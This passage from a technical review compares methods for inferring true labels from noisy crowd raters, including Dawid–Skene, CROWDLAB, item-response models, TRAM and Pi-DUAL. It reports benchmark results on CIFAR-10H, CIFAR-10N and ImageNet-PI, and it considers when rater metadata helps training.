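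A confusion matrix for each rater shows which classes that rater confuses, but it requires estimating many more numbers. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that the full matrix often overfits small datasets, and describes simpler versions with one number per class or only one per rater. Another compromise is to use the error model to estimate how likely a label is to be wrong, and a single table, estimated from all raters together, to determine which classes people confuse.

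### Estimating everything together without gold items

Raykar and colleagues wanted to train classifiers on radiologists' opinions, where finding the true answer requires a biopsy. Their method works in rounds, like Dawid and Skene's, but also trains a classifier on the items. Each item's initial probability of "yes" is the share of raters who said "yes". Each round uses the current probabilities to estimate the raters' accuracy and train the classifier, then recalculates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, with the classifier's prediction as the prior. The new probability of "yes" is ap / (ap + b(1 − p)), where p is the classifier's predicted probability of "yes", a is the probability of the observed labels if the truth is "yes", and b is their probability if it is "no".

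To estimate the raters' accuracy, the organisation can fit a logistic regression that predicts error from the metadata, instead of giving each rater fixed error rates. Each label enters the regression twice, once as if the true answer were "yes" and once as if it were "no", weighted by the current probability of each answer. The regression gives every label its own error probability, which the organisation then uses in Bayes' rule. If some gold items are available, the organisation can hold their answers fixed throughout.

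According to the survey *Crowd Labeling* (2013), Ruvolo and colleagues modelled a rater's expertise as a weighted sum of known features, such as age and education. The survey's main objection is that someone has to choose the features and record them for every rater and item. In *Leveraging Side Information to Improve Label Quality Control in Crowd-Sourcing*, Jin, Carman and colleagues used demographics and personality traits, and reported better estimates when labels are sparse. In *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019), Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues used a small neural network to predict whether a given rater will be right about a given item, so the model can treat a rater as an expert on one subject and unreliable on another. Their network takes only the item and the rater's identity, but time on task could be another input. Its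 many parameters make it hard to train from scratch, so they first trained it on labels from a simpler method, such as majority vote.

Without gold items, all these models treat disagreement as error. If most raters hurry and make the same mistake, an error model could estimate that slow answers are more likely to be wrong than fast ones.

In Raykar and colleagues' tests, their method's estimated labels improved on majority vote by less with real radiologists than with simulated ones. They took 2,115 suspicious regions from mammograms with known biopsy results and simulated two good radiologists and three poor ones. They scored the estimated labels by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Their method scored 0.991 and majority vote 0.962. With one good radiologist and seven poor ones, the scores were 0.967 and 0.872. But the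 simulated radiologists made independent errors, as the method assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the scores were 0.944 and 0.937, a difference that could easily be chance. The classifier improved more on the real data, scoring 0.879 with their method and 0.828 with majority vote. A classifier trained on the biopsy results scored 0.909.

### Weighing raters against a classifier

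CROWDLAB, the method of Goh and colleagues, averages opinions instead of multiplying odds. The classifier contributes its probability for each class. Each rater contributes a probability P for the class they chose, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. P is the same for every rater and equals the average rate at which raters agree with the majority. The raters differ in how much weight they have in the average:

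weight of a rater = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − m)

Here s is how often the rater agrees with others who labelled the same items, and m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. A rater with perfect agreement gets a weight of 1, and one whose s is no higher than m gets 0. Goh and colleagues compute the classifier's weight with the same formula, replacing s with the classifier's accuracy against the majority labels, and then multiply the result by the square root of the average number of labels per item.

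With ten equally common classes, m is 0.10. A rater with 82% agreement has a weight of 0.8. A classifier with 91% accuracy has a weight of 0.9, which doubles to 1.8 if items have four labels on average. Suppose an item has only this rater's label, "deer", while the classifier gives horse a probability of 90% and deer 5%. If P is 0.85, the weighted average is 63% for horse and 30% for deer, so the method would change the label to horse.

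Goh and colleagues tested this on a difficult subset of CIFAR-10H. They started with the 25 least accurate raters and added others, from worst to best, until every image had at least one label, which took 511 raters. They then measured how well each method found errors in the majority-vote labels. Each score below is the number of errors among the labels a method ranked most suspect, divided by the number in a random sample of the same size.

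| Method | Weaker classifier, top 100 | Weaker classifier, top 500 | Stronger classifier, top 100 | Stronger classifier, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among raters | 6.3 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.3 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Bayes' rule with the classifier as prior | 11.7 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| Classifier alone | 19.2 | 10.2 | 21.9 | 12.8 |
| CROWDLAB | 17.8 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 13.8 |

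CROWDLAB was best at finding the top 500, but ignoring the individual raters and trusting the classifier worked slightly better for the top 100. Bayes' rule did surprisingly badly. It used a full confusion matrix for each rater, and with 200 labels per rater and ten classes, each row was estimated from about 20 labels. Bayes' rule also multiplies the estimates, which compounds any overconfidence, whereas averaging limits how far one bad estimate can move the result. CROWDLAB depends on a good classifier, though, and photographs of common objects are a favourable case for classifiers.

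This test used only the rater's identity as metadata. Goh and colleagues did not try an error model, but one would fit easily into the formula, with its estimated chance of error for each label replacing 1 − s. A hurried answer would then have less weight than the same rater's other answers.

### Allowing for hard items

CROWDLAB and the Bayesian calculation both assign a rater the same reliability on every item, unless metadata changes it. The item-response models that Wullschleger and colleagues tested also account for the difficulty of each item. This partly corrects for raters making the same mistake, because agreement counts for less on an item that looks hard.

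Estimates of ability and difficulty usually come from exams with an answer key. To manage without one, Wullschleger and colleagues work in rounds, as Dawid and Skene do, starting from the majority vote and using the amount of disagreement on an item as a first guess at its difficulty. They need to start from the majority vote because, with two classes, the model fits the data equally well if every label is reversed and every ability and difficulty changes sign.

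Wullschleger and colleagues compared their estimates with those from models given the true labels. The estimates of rater ability were close on every dataset except CIFAR-10N. The estimates of item difficulty were less reliable, as expected when most items have between three and ten labels. Richer models also estimated how easily a rater could guess the answer, and those estimates were the least reliable.

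For tasks with many classes, the researchers tried either spreading errors evenly over the wrong classes or estimating which classes each rater confuses. On the look-alike animals of dopanim, majority vote had an F1 score of 0.812, and the simplest model with evenly spread errors had 0.825. The best model with estimated confusions had 0.846, almost the same as Dawid–Skene's 0.843. When they replaced some raters' labels with random ones, Dawid–Skene did better than the item-response models if there were few such raters, but worse if there were many. These results are consistent with the observation in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) that no method for inferring true labels was clearly best.

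Wullschleger and colleagues did not use time on task or tenure. The model could include either as a term added to ability, so that, for example, a rater's effective ability falls when they hurry.

### What to do with a doubtful label

Once every item has a probability for each answer, the simplest correction is to replace the recorded label with the most probable answer. In the first version of the three-rater example, the new label would be "yes", with a 16% chance of being wrong. In the version with the hurried answer, it would be "no", with a 46% chance of being wrong. After replacement, the dataset would no longer show that the second label is much less certain than the first. If a classifier supplied the prior, replacing labels can also train the classifier on its own mistakes in the next round.

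Softening keeps the doubt by training the model on a target of 84% "yes" and 16% "no", so its loss is lowest when it predicts those probabilities. For software that accepts only plain labels, Raykar and colleagues suggest copying the item, so that a probability of 0.8 becomes eight copies labelled "yes" and two labelled "no". How the probabilities are calculated matters more than the format of the labels. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) describes soft labels that weight each vote by the rater's estimated accuracy on the class they chose. With weights of 0.95 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.60 for C, "yes" gets 42% of the vote instead of 84%, because C, who is right 60% of the time, still has nearly two-thirds of A's influence.

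Down-weighting keeps the recorded label but reduces its contribution to the loss. It suits tasks with many classes, where the organisation may know a label is doubtful but not which class should replace it. But the loss on a down-weighted "yes" is still lowest when the model predicts "yes" with certainty, so a network that trains for long enough can memorise the label.

Dropping the label prevents this, but among labels with a 25% chance of error, the organisation throws away three correct ones for each wrong one. Most of the discarded labels are for hard items, because raters make the most errors on those.

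Relabelling an item costs money, so it matters which items are chosen. Suppose a fourth rater with a 10% error rate is added to the three-rater example. In both versions this rater's answer would decide the label, which would then be right 90% of the time. Where the probability of "yes" was 84%, the chance of a correct label rises from 84% to 90%, a gain of 6 percentage points. Where it was 46%, the chance rises from 54% to 90%, a gain of 36 points for the same price. An error model could therefore be worth having even if it only identifies such items.

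Wullschleger and colleagues' experiments let us compare replacing and softening labels. They trained classifiers on the majority label, on the raw share of votes for each class, and on the probabilities from Dawid–Skene. The table gives the F1 scores on clean test items, along with the score after training on the true labels.

| Dataset | Majority label | Vote shares | Dawid–Skene probabilities | True labels |
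|---|---|---|---|---|
| dopanim (animals) | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.819 | 0.909 |
| Music genres | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.677 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.695 | 0.697 |
| Sentence inference | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.680 | 0.677 |
| CIFAR-10H | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.884 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10N | 0.914 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.933 |

Vote shares beat the majority label on five of the six datasets, though several of the differences could be due to chance. Allowing for the raters' reliability helped most on the animal and music datasets, where the majority was wrong on 19% and 30% of items. Where the majority was usually right, it had little effect or did some harm. On CIFAR-10H, vote shares from about 51 raters per image even beat the true labels, presumably because they reflect which images resemble another class.

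Wullschleger and colleagues also tested *forward correction*, which leaves the labels unchanged. The classifier predicts the true class, a model of the rater converts this into a prediction of the rater's label, and training compares that prediction with the rater's actual label. With item-response models of the raters, this scored about 0.92 on CIFAR-10H but only about 0.78 on dopanim, below the majority label. Across all six datasets, no method significantly improved both the F1 score and the calibration of the classifier's probabilities. The researchers did not tune the training settings for each method, and doing so could change the methods' ranking.

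### Filtering labels or whole raters

An organisation can also remove every label from a rater with a poor record. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, point out that spammers can dominate a crowdsourced dataset. Removal is often unnecessary under Bayes' rule, because a rater who guesses already has a weight of zero, and one with a 40% error rate still contributes a little evidence. Removing C from the three-rater example raises the probability of "yes" from 84% to 89%. The main benefit of removing a bad rater is that the organisation stops paying for useless labels.

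Harvey and colleagues studied how people make these decisions by reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers in North America who had worked on labelling projects, nine of whom had also managed one. When quality is too low, teams either collect new labels or filter the existing ones. If they filter, they have to choose a measure and a threshold, and decide whether to remove all the labels on an item or all the labels from a rater. With per-label metadata, they can remove single labels instead, such as A's two-second answer, and keep the rest of A's work.

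The interviewees tended to see errors as honest mistakes, caused by tiredness or by shortcuts such as judging a text from its keywords. At this stage, they found it hardest to decide whether to combine labels at all. Several believed that some items were ambiguous but needed a single answer for the next stage of the project. A sample of ten researchers is too small to show how common these views are, and commercial labelling firms may work differently.

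Harvey and colleagues argue that the remedy should depend on the cause. Retraining or removing raters makes sense if they did not follow the instructions. If the instructions are unclear, the team should rewrite them, and if the item itself lacks the necessary information, the team should process the data differently or drop the item. Harvey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which managers treated low agreement as rater error and refused to pay many raters. They call this an objectionable labour practice and point out that it also leaves the task unclear.

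An error model alone cannot separate these causes, because each can produce the same high chance of error. Estimates of each rater's accuracy on each class can help. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) recommends using models that produce these estimates to improve instructions and training, because the estimates reveal patterns that a single agreement score hides. If most raters label memos as letters, the definition of a memo is more likely to be at fault than the raters. Harvey and colleagues also suggest letting raters mark an item as impossible to label, and giving the same item to the same rater twice to see whether their answer changes. They cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported repeating items this way.

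## How can a model learn from metadata it will not have in use?

An app that names the animal in a photograph receives only the photograph. No rater has labelled it, so the app's model gets no rater ID, time on task or past error rate. A model that needs those inputs will not work in the app, even if it did well in training.

Rater metadata that is available in training but not in use is one kind of *privileged information*. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses biopsies to help train an image classifier, which must then work from the image alone. Vapnik and Vashist introduced the idea in 2009 for support vector machines, an older type of classifier, and used the extra information to model how hard each training example was.

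The methods in this section feed the metadata into training itself, unlike correction by Bayes' rule. Each training example consists of an item x, metadata a and a recorded label y.

### The test datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few relabelled photo collections, for which researchers have both the noisy and the original labels.

| Dataset | Training labels | Who gave them | Metadata | Wrong labels |
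|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H "worst" | 10,000 | People | Rater ID, time on task and number of earlier labels, for every label | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10N "worst" | 50,000 | People | Rater IDs and times, averaged over batches | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | 50,000 | People | Rater IDs and times, averaged over batches | 40.2% |
| ImageNet-PI, low noise | 1.28 million | 16 neural networks | The network's ID, size, accuracy and confidence in the label | 48.1% |
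| ImageNet-PI, high noise | 1.28 million | 16 neural networks | The same | 83.8% |

CIFAR-100N has 100 classes and the other two CIFAR datasets have ten. The CIFAR-10H raters relabelled the original test set of 10,000 photographs, so researchers train on those and test on the 50,000 original training photographs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues built ImageNet-PI by flattening a network's predicted probabilities to add noise, then drawing each label at random from them. Its errors are therefore uneven like human errors, with two similar dog breeds confused far more often than a dog and a chair.

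The "worst" versions use a wrong label for every photograph that has at least one wrong label. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels per photograph, and about 95% of them are right. The "uniform" version uses one label per photograph, chosen at random, so about 95% of its labels are also right. Only 35% of the labels in the "worst" version are right, because most photographs have at least one wrong label.

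This selection makes a rater's ID much more informative about a label than it would be in an ordinary dataset. A wrong label in CIFAR-10H had about a 1 in 4 chance of entering the "worst" version, and a right label about 1 in 140. On average, a careless rater who got 80 of 200 labels wrong would contribute about 20 wrong labels and one right one, so nearly all the labels under that rater's ID would be errors. A careful rater with four errors would contribute perhaps one wrong label and one or two right ones. The selection also favours slips on easy photographs. If 50 raters say "horse" and one says "deer", the "deer" label always gets in, whereas each of 20 wrong labels on a hard photograph has only a 1 in 20 chance.

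### A network with two heads

Collier and colleagues call their method TRAM, for "transfer and marginalize". It uses one network with a shared body and two output layers, or heads. The body turns the photograph into a list of features. Training then works as follows:

1. The metadata head receives the features and the metadata, and predicts the recorded label. Its errors adjust both the head and the body.
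2. The plain head receives only the features and predicts the same label. Its errors adjust only the head itself.
3. After training, the metadata head is discarded. The body and the plain head form the finished classifier, which costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

Writing φ(x) for the features, π for the metadata head and ψ for the plain head, the training loss is

ℓ(π(φ(x), a), y) + ℓ(ψ(φ(x)), y)

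where a "stop-gradient" in the second term prevents it from changing φ.

Suppose rater 17 answers at random. The metadata head can use the rater's ID to account for the randomness, so training puts little pressure on the body to fit those answers from the photographs. The plain head doesn't receive the ID, so training does push it to fit them from the photographs, but it cannot change the body. It uses features shaped mostly by labels that can be predicted from the photographs.

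Collier and colleagues checked this on simulated data in which 30% of the labels came from a rater who ignored the item. They trained one network with a flag marking that rater and one without, froze the features of both, and fitted a simple classifier on top of each. The classifier agreed with the best possible classifier 96.7% of the time when its features came from the network trained with the flag, and 91.0% of the time when they came from the network trained without it.

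### Averaging and distillation

TRAM is meant as a cheap substitute for averaging over the metadata. A network that takes both the photograph and the metadata can predict what any given rater would say. To classify a new photograph, one can ask it about many raters and average the answers:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x), summed over the possible metadata a

If the network predicts that Ana would say "horse" with probability 90% and Ben with probability 60%, and either is equally likely to get the photograph, the average is 75%. Nobody knows p(a | x), the probability of metadata a for photograph x, so researchers usually assume that it is the same for all photographs. That is reasonable for rater IDs if the platform assigns photographs at random, but wrong for time on task, since hard photographs take longer. Averaging is also slow, because the network has to make a prediction for every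 sampled combination of metadata.

*Mean imputation* is a shortcut that runs the model once with the average metadata as input. With 82 raters, each rater's ID is a list of 82 numbers, with a single 1 and the rest 0. The average of these IDs is a list of small fractions, which describes a blend of all the raters.

*Distillation* trains two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns from the photographs and the metadata, and its predicted probabilities then help to train the student, which receives only the photographs. The student's loss is (1 − λ) times its loss on the recorded label plus λ times its loss on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher has learned that rater 17's labels are unreliable, its probabilities for that rater's photographs should be less extreme than the recorded labels.

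Collier and colleagues compared these methods on 16,400 CIFAR-10H labels from 82 raters, with rater ID, reaction time and number of earlier labels as metadata. Of these labels, 79.4% were right. They also relabelled ImageNet with 16 neural networks and a 17th "rater" that supplied a tenth of the labels at random. Of these labels, 68.3% were right.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10H | Accuracy, relabelled ImageNet |
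|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no metadata | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| Mean imputation | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| Averaging over metadata | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| TRAM | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| Distillation without metadata | 70.1% | 72.6% |
| Distillation with metadata | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| TRAM with distillation | 71.8% | 73.8% |

TRAM gained about 3 points over standard training on CIFAR-10H, averaged over 20 runs, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. Mean imputation, which fills in the missing metadata with its average, gained just as much there but failed badly on ImageNet, so TRAM is the safer choice. Mean imputation may have failed because the averaged metadata resembled no real rater.

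The distillation results weaken the case for metadata. Distilling a network into a copy of itself without any metadata worked as well as TRAM on both datasets, and giving the teacher metadata added almost nothing. Metadata did seem to help when TRAM and distillation were combined, improving on plain distillation by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10H and 1.2 on ImageNet.

The CIFAR-10H labels were also a favourable sample. Collier and colleagues took every label from the 41 raters who were right less than 85% of the time and added 41 of the other 2,530 raters, so half of the raters in the test were among the worst 2% in the dataset. With the "uniform" version, which is close to what an organisation would collect, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured accuracy of 85.8% for standard training, 85.1% for TRAM and 85.9% for averaging. These labels had little noise to remove, and metadata did not help.

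### Why a random number can help

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues improved TRAM by attaching a different list of random numbers to every training label. Their version, *TRAM++*, gives the metadata head this list, which contains no information about the rater, along with the real metadata.

This works because a network can memorise a wrong label more easily from a random identifier than from an image. When a network learns that one particular photograph of a horse has the label "deer", it has no rule to apply, so it uses the photograph's details only to recognise that photograph. The identifier can serve the same purpose. If the metadata head can memorise the wrong label from the identifier, the body no longer has to store it in the features. Right labels are less affected, because the network usually learns the patterns behind them before it memorises anything.

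| Dataset | Standard training | TRAM | TRAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H "worst" | 55.0% | 64.9% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10N "worst" | 80.6% | 80.5% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4% | 59.7% | 61.1% |
| ImageNet-PI, high noise | 47.7% | 53.3% | 53.9% |

On the two datasets with batch-averaged metadata, TRAM alone gained nothing over standard training, while TRAM++ gained 3.3 and 0.7 points. Some of this gain may come from tuning rather than from the random identifiers, because the researchers tuned the size of the metadata head and the weight of the plain head's loss for TRAM++ but left both fixed for TRAM. But random identifiers also raised the accuracy of averaging on all three CIFAR datasets, by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10H.

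Random identifiers can make a model less accurate. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues combined TRAM with output layers that let the amount of label noise vary from photograph to photograph. This combination scored 67.7% on CIFAR-10H, but adding random identifiers cut the score to 56.5%. The researchers suspect that the network had begun to use the identifiers to memorise correct labels as well as wrong ones, leaving the body of the network with less to learn from. They could not explain why this happened only with these layers.

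TRAM also combines well with a method that gives each training label its own adjustable correction and needs no metadata. On CIFAR-10H, that method scored 59.2% alone and 70.9% after a first round of training with TRAM. On CIFAR-10N, the method scored 87.9% alone, and TRAM added only 0.6 points.

### Separating right labels from wrong ones

TRAM's plain head still trains on every label, including the wrong ones. The same is true in effect of averaging, which predicts what a typical rater would say and not what is in the photograph. Wang, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Pi-DUAL*, tried to avoid this with three small networks in place of two heads:

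h(x, a) = [1 − γ(a)] · f(x) + γ(a) · ε(a)

The *prediction network* f receives only the photograph and gives each class a score. The *noise network* ε also scores each class, but receives only the metadata. The *gate* γ receives only the metadata too, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each network contributes to the combined scores h. Training adjusts all three so that h matches the recorded labels, and only f is kept afterwards.

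Suppose that, for the horse a hurried rater called "deer", the prediction network scores horse at 4 and deer at 0, while the noise network scores horse at 0 and deer at 5. If the gate is at 0.9, the combined scores are 0.4 for horse and 4.5 for deer, which gives "deer" a probability of 98%. The loss is then close to zero, so training barely changes the prediction network, which still predicts "horse". If the gate is at 0.1, "deer" gets a probability of only 4%, and the large loss pushes the prediction network towards the wrong answer.

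The training data doesn't mark which labels are wrong, but most right labels are easy to predict from the photographs, so the prediction network soon fits them. Labels that it cannot fit are easier to explain through the metadata, and if many of them share a rater ID, the gate opens for that rater. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear version of the method, the bias from wrong labels depends on how many labels the gate sorts wrongly, rather than on how many are wrong, as in ordinary regression. However, the model has to estimate more from fewer labels.

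Like TRAM++, Pi-DUAL adds a random identifier to each label's metadata. The table includes a version that had nothing but these identifiers.

| Method | CIFAR-10H "worst" | CIFAR-10N "worst" | CIFAR-100N | ImageNet-PI, low noise | ImageNet-PI, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 51.1% | 80.6% | 60.4% | 68.2% | 47.2% |
| Best of three rivals without metadata | 51.3% | 86.6% | 64.0% | 69.4% | 51.9% |
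| TRAM++ | 66.8% | 83.9% | 61.1% | 69.5% | 53.8% |
| Pi-DUAL, random identifiers only | 53.5% | 83.7% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 47.0% |
| Pi-DUAL | 71.3% | 84.9% | 64.2% | 71.6% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10H, Pi-DUAL beat standard training by 20 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared without the real metadata. ImageNet-PI shows the same pattern. On CIFAR-10N, however, random identifiers alone gave 3.1 of the 4.3 points gained, and a method with no metadata did better than Pi-DUAL, so the batch averages that CIFAR-10N provides as metadata evidently add little.

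The 20-point gap would be 16 points if measured against the 55.0% that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had found for standard training on the same dataset. These figures come from stopping each method when it did best on held-out noisy labels. Without early stopping, standard training fell to 42.4% as it memorised the errors, while Pi-DUAL scored 73.8%.

More elaborate methods without metadata compete much better with Pi-DUAL. DivideMix trains two networks, each of which identifies suspect labels for the other, and treats the photographs with those labels as unlabelled. It scored 71.7% on CIFAR-10H, level with Pi-DUAL. When Wang and colleagues added two comparable training techniques to Pi-DUAL, it reached 83.2%, so metadata still gave it a large lead on this dataset. On CIFAR-10N, the two methods both scored about 93%, and on CIFAR-100N DivideMix scored higher, with 71.1% against 68.0%. An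 organisation with only batch averages might as well use DivideMix, if it has the computing power to train two networks.

### Finding the wrong labels

Pi-DUAL can also flag suspect labels for people to check, either by finding labels to which the trained prediction network gives a low probability or by finding labels where the gate is open.

Wang and colleagues scored both the gate and the prediction network by AUC, here the chance that a wrong label ranks as more suspect than a right one (0.5 for guessing). On CIFAR-10H, the gate scored 0.98 and the prediction network 0.95, compared with 0.81 for a network with standard training. On CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the gate scored only 0.81 and 0.73, because batch averages cannot identify individual bad labels. The prediction network scored 0.96 and 0.91 on these datasets, slightly above standard training at 0.95 and 0.88.

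Pi-DUAL's gate reached an AUC of 0.98 without using the photographs, while Goyal and colleagues got only weak predictions from raters' histories and behaviour, but the two tasks are very different. Goyal and colleagues predicted errors in labels that their model had not trained on. Pi-DUAL's gate sorts its own training labels, after a long process in which the prediction network has in effect compared each one with its photograph, and the random identifiers let the gate store the result for each label. The gate also benefits from the "worst" selection, which fills some raters' records almost entirely with errors. The result is good evidence that Pi-DUAL can clean a dataset like this one, but it doesn't show that metadata alone could flag errors in new labels with anything like that accuracy.

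### Do mistakes depend only on the metadata?

Pi-DUAL's formula assumes that a correct label follows from the photograph and a wrong one follows from the metadata. But real raters' mistakes also depend on the photograph. The dopanim raters mostly confused animals that look alike, so the photograph was a good predictor of their mistakes.

Wang and colleagues dropped the assumption by giving the noise network the photograph as well. Accuracy fell from 71.3% to 57.8% on CIFAR-10H, from 84.9% to 82.5% on CIFAR-10N and from 64.2% to 43.6% on CIFAR-100N. The restriction is clearly useful, but this doesn't show that the assumption is true, because a noise network that receives the photograph can learn what the prediction network should learn, whatever the real cause of the errors.

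ImageNet-PI is a better test because its labeling mistakes depend on the photograph by construction. A network that mistakes one breed of dog for another does so because of the picture. Pi-DUAL still gained 15 points on the high-noise version. The noise network reproduced only about 0.1% of the wrong labels, and removing it left accuracy unchanged at 62.3%. The gain came from the gate, which reduced the influence of labels that the metadata marked as doubtful. For that, the metadata only has to indicate *whether* a label is wrong. On CIFAR-10H, by contrast, removing either the gate or the noise network lowered accuracy to about 60%.

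So the assumption can fail in one way without much harm. Failure would presumably do more harm if reliable raters all made the same mistake, such as filing memos as letters, because the metadata would not distinguish those labels from correct ones. None of these experiments tests that case. The "worst" version of CIFAR-10H is almost the opposite, because it has many mistakes that only one rater made, on easy photographs.

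Wang and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the metadata with random values. With a quarter corrupted, accuracy on CIFAR-10H fell from 71.3% to 66.4%, so modest errors in the logs are tolerable. With three quarters corrupted, accuracy was 52.6%, about the same as standard training, and with all of it corrupted, accuracy was 47.2%, worse than having no metadata.

### Which metadata matters?

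The most direct test of which metadata helped on CIFAR-10H removed one kind at a time from Pi-DUAL. Accuracy was 71.3% with all the metadata and 55.9% without rater IDs, so removing them eliminated most of the gain. Accuracy rose slightly, to 73.6% without time on task and to 74.4% without the rater's position in the session. Repeated runs of the full version varied by about 3 points, so these increases may be due to chance, but there is no sign that either kind of metadata helped.

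This agrees with the finding that past errors predict mistakes better than time or tenure do, since an ID lets the network learn each rater's record of errors. But it is a limited test of tenure, because each rater worked for only one short session.

### Is it the metadata or the design?

Adding metadata to a network also adds heads, parameters and tuning, any of which might improve accuracy. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* that these additions explain the published gains from both distillation and TRAM. When they reran earlier experiments, the advantage sometimes disappeared if the ordinary model trained for longer, and sometimes remained when a constant replaced the privileged information. In one simulation, the privileged information was each example's exact distance from the boundary between the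 classes. Distillation raised accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 training examples, but with 2,000 the ordinary model reached 95% by itself.

They also tested the methods on four real datasets from fields such as e-commerce, healthcare and aeronautics, and found no improvement over models without privileged information. In e-commerce, privileged information can mean a customer's click after the prediction, which differs greatly from a record of who gave a label. The result shows that privileged information does not always help, but it is less relevant to noisy labels from known raters.

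The criticism has some force for TRAM, because distillation without metadata did just as well. But some evidence suggests that the metadata matters too. When Collier and colleagues removed the confidence scores on ImageNet and left only the network IDs, TRAM's gain shrank from 0.8 points to 0.3, which would not happen if the whole gain came from the design. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also found large changes in accuracy when they swapped the metadata and kept the design.

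The criticism doesn't explain Pi-DUAL's results on CIFAR-10H, where a version with the same three networks but only random identifiers scored 18 points lower. On CIFAR-10N, the same comparison gives a difference of 1.2 points, so the design does account for most of the gain there.

Bokov and colleagues suggest separating how much privileged information could help from how much of that benefit a deployed model keeps. They compare two idealised learners, one that always has the information, even in use, and one that never does. For each learner, they average exp(−λr) over all the models it could choose before training, where r is a model's error on the training data and λ sets how strongly errors count. Their measure is the difference between the logarithms of the two averages. If it is positive, the learner with the information has the better guaranteed limit on its error. In principle, an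 organisation could calculate this from training data alone before committing to a method.

The measure tracked real gains in Bokov and colleagues' experiments, which used small statistical models and no rater metadata. A positive value does not guarantee a better classifier, because the step that removes the information can also remove the benefit. Computing such averages for a large neural network would also be hard.

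### Successors for language models

The general idea has spread to training language-model agents. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), which does not involve raters, an agent receives an extra analysis of a task during training only if its success rate without help is below a threshold.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, return to raters, with a simpler method than Pi-DUAL for fine-tuning language models. It needs only the rater's ID. Each rater i has an expertise βᵢ between 0 and 1, and with K possible labels the method assumes that

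p(label | text, rater i) = βᵢ · (the model's probability for the label) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

A rater with an expertise of 1 gives the answer the model would give if it were right, and one with an expertise of 0 guesses. Training adjusts the model and the expertise values together, and the model is then used without the rater term. This is a form of forward correction, which Wullschleger and colleagues describe as perhaps the most common way to train on individual raters' labels. Other versions give each rater a full confusion matrix, or adjust one shared matrix for each rater.

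With this formula, implausible labels from poor raters have little effect on the model. Suppose a rater marks a comment as a personal attack, and the model gives that label a probability of 10%. With two classes, the label has 79% of its normal effect on training if the rater's expertise is 0.95, but only 5% if it is 0.2.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on crowd labels for personal attacks, toxic comments and film reviews, using language models with up to 780 million parameters. REALM came first in all 12 comparisons and beat the best alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average. The alternatives included ordinary fine-tuning on labels combined by majority vote or Dawid–Skene. Unlike REALM, both of these methods need several labels per item. In simulations with three raters, REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 settings, including some in which the raters' errors were not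 random guesses.

The researchers again selected the real data so that raters would differ in quality. For personal attacks, they kept the 150 best and 150 worst of 4,048 raters. Some raters in that dataset agreed with the correct labels only 9% of the time. Bayes' rule could make use of such raters by reversing their answers, but REALM cannot, because it treats no rater as worse than a guesser. REALM also gives a rater the same expertise for every label within a task, so it gives the rater's two-second answers as much weight as their careful ones.

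## When does metadata help, and when does it do harm?

Metadata is evidence about a label only if it adds information that the item does not already provide. Suppose a clear photograph of a horse goes at random to one of two raters. Ana always answers "horse", while Ben tosses a coin between "horse" and "deer". If we don't know who the rater is, the probability that the label will be "horse" is 75%. If we do, it is 100% for Ana and 50% for Ben.

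Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Given only the photograph, the label in this example has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Given the rater as well, the entropy is 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben, an average of 0.5. The difference of 0.31 bits is the *conditional mutual information*:

I(label; metadata | item) = H(label | item) − H(label | item, metadata)

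Collier and colleagues assume that this quantity is above zero. If Ana and Ben made the same mistakes equally often, it would be zero and their names would be useless. Time on task may add less than it seems to, because it partly reflects how difficult the item is, which can also be seen from the item itself. In dopanim, a dataset of look-alike animals, raters took about half a second longer on the photographs that a classifier was least sure about.

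Metadata that meets the condition may not improve the model, because the finished model has to work without it. Metadata can also help without meeting the condition. In TRAM++, random identifiers often raised accuracy by changing how the network memorised errors, even though they contain no information about the label.

### Two conditions from a linear model

Collier and colleagues worked out when metadata helps in linear regression, where the label is a number, such as a mark for an essay. They assume that

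y = x·w + a·v + ε

where x describes the item, a is the metadata, w and v are weights, and ε is random noise. One regression ignores the metadata. The other estimates w and v together and, when predicting, fills in the average metadata for items like the new one. The second regression has the lower expected error if at least one of two quantities is large enough.

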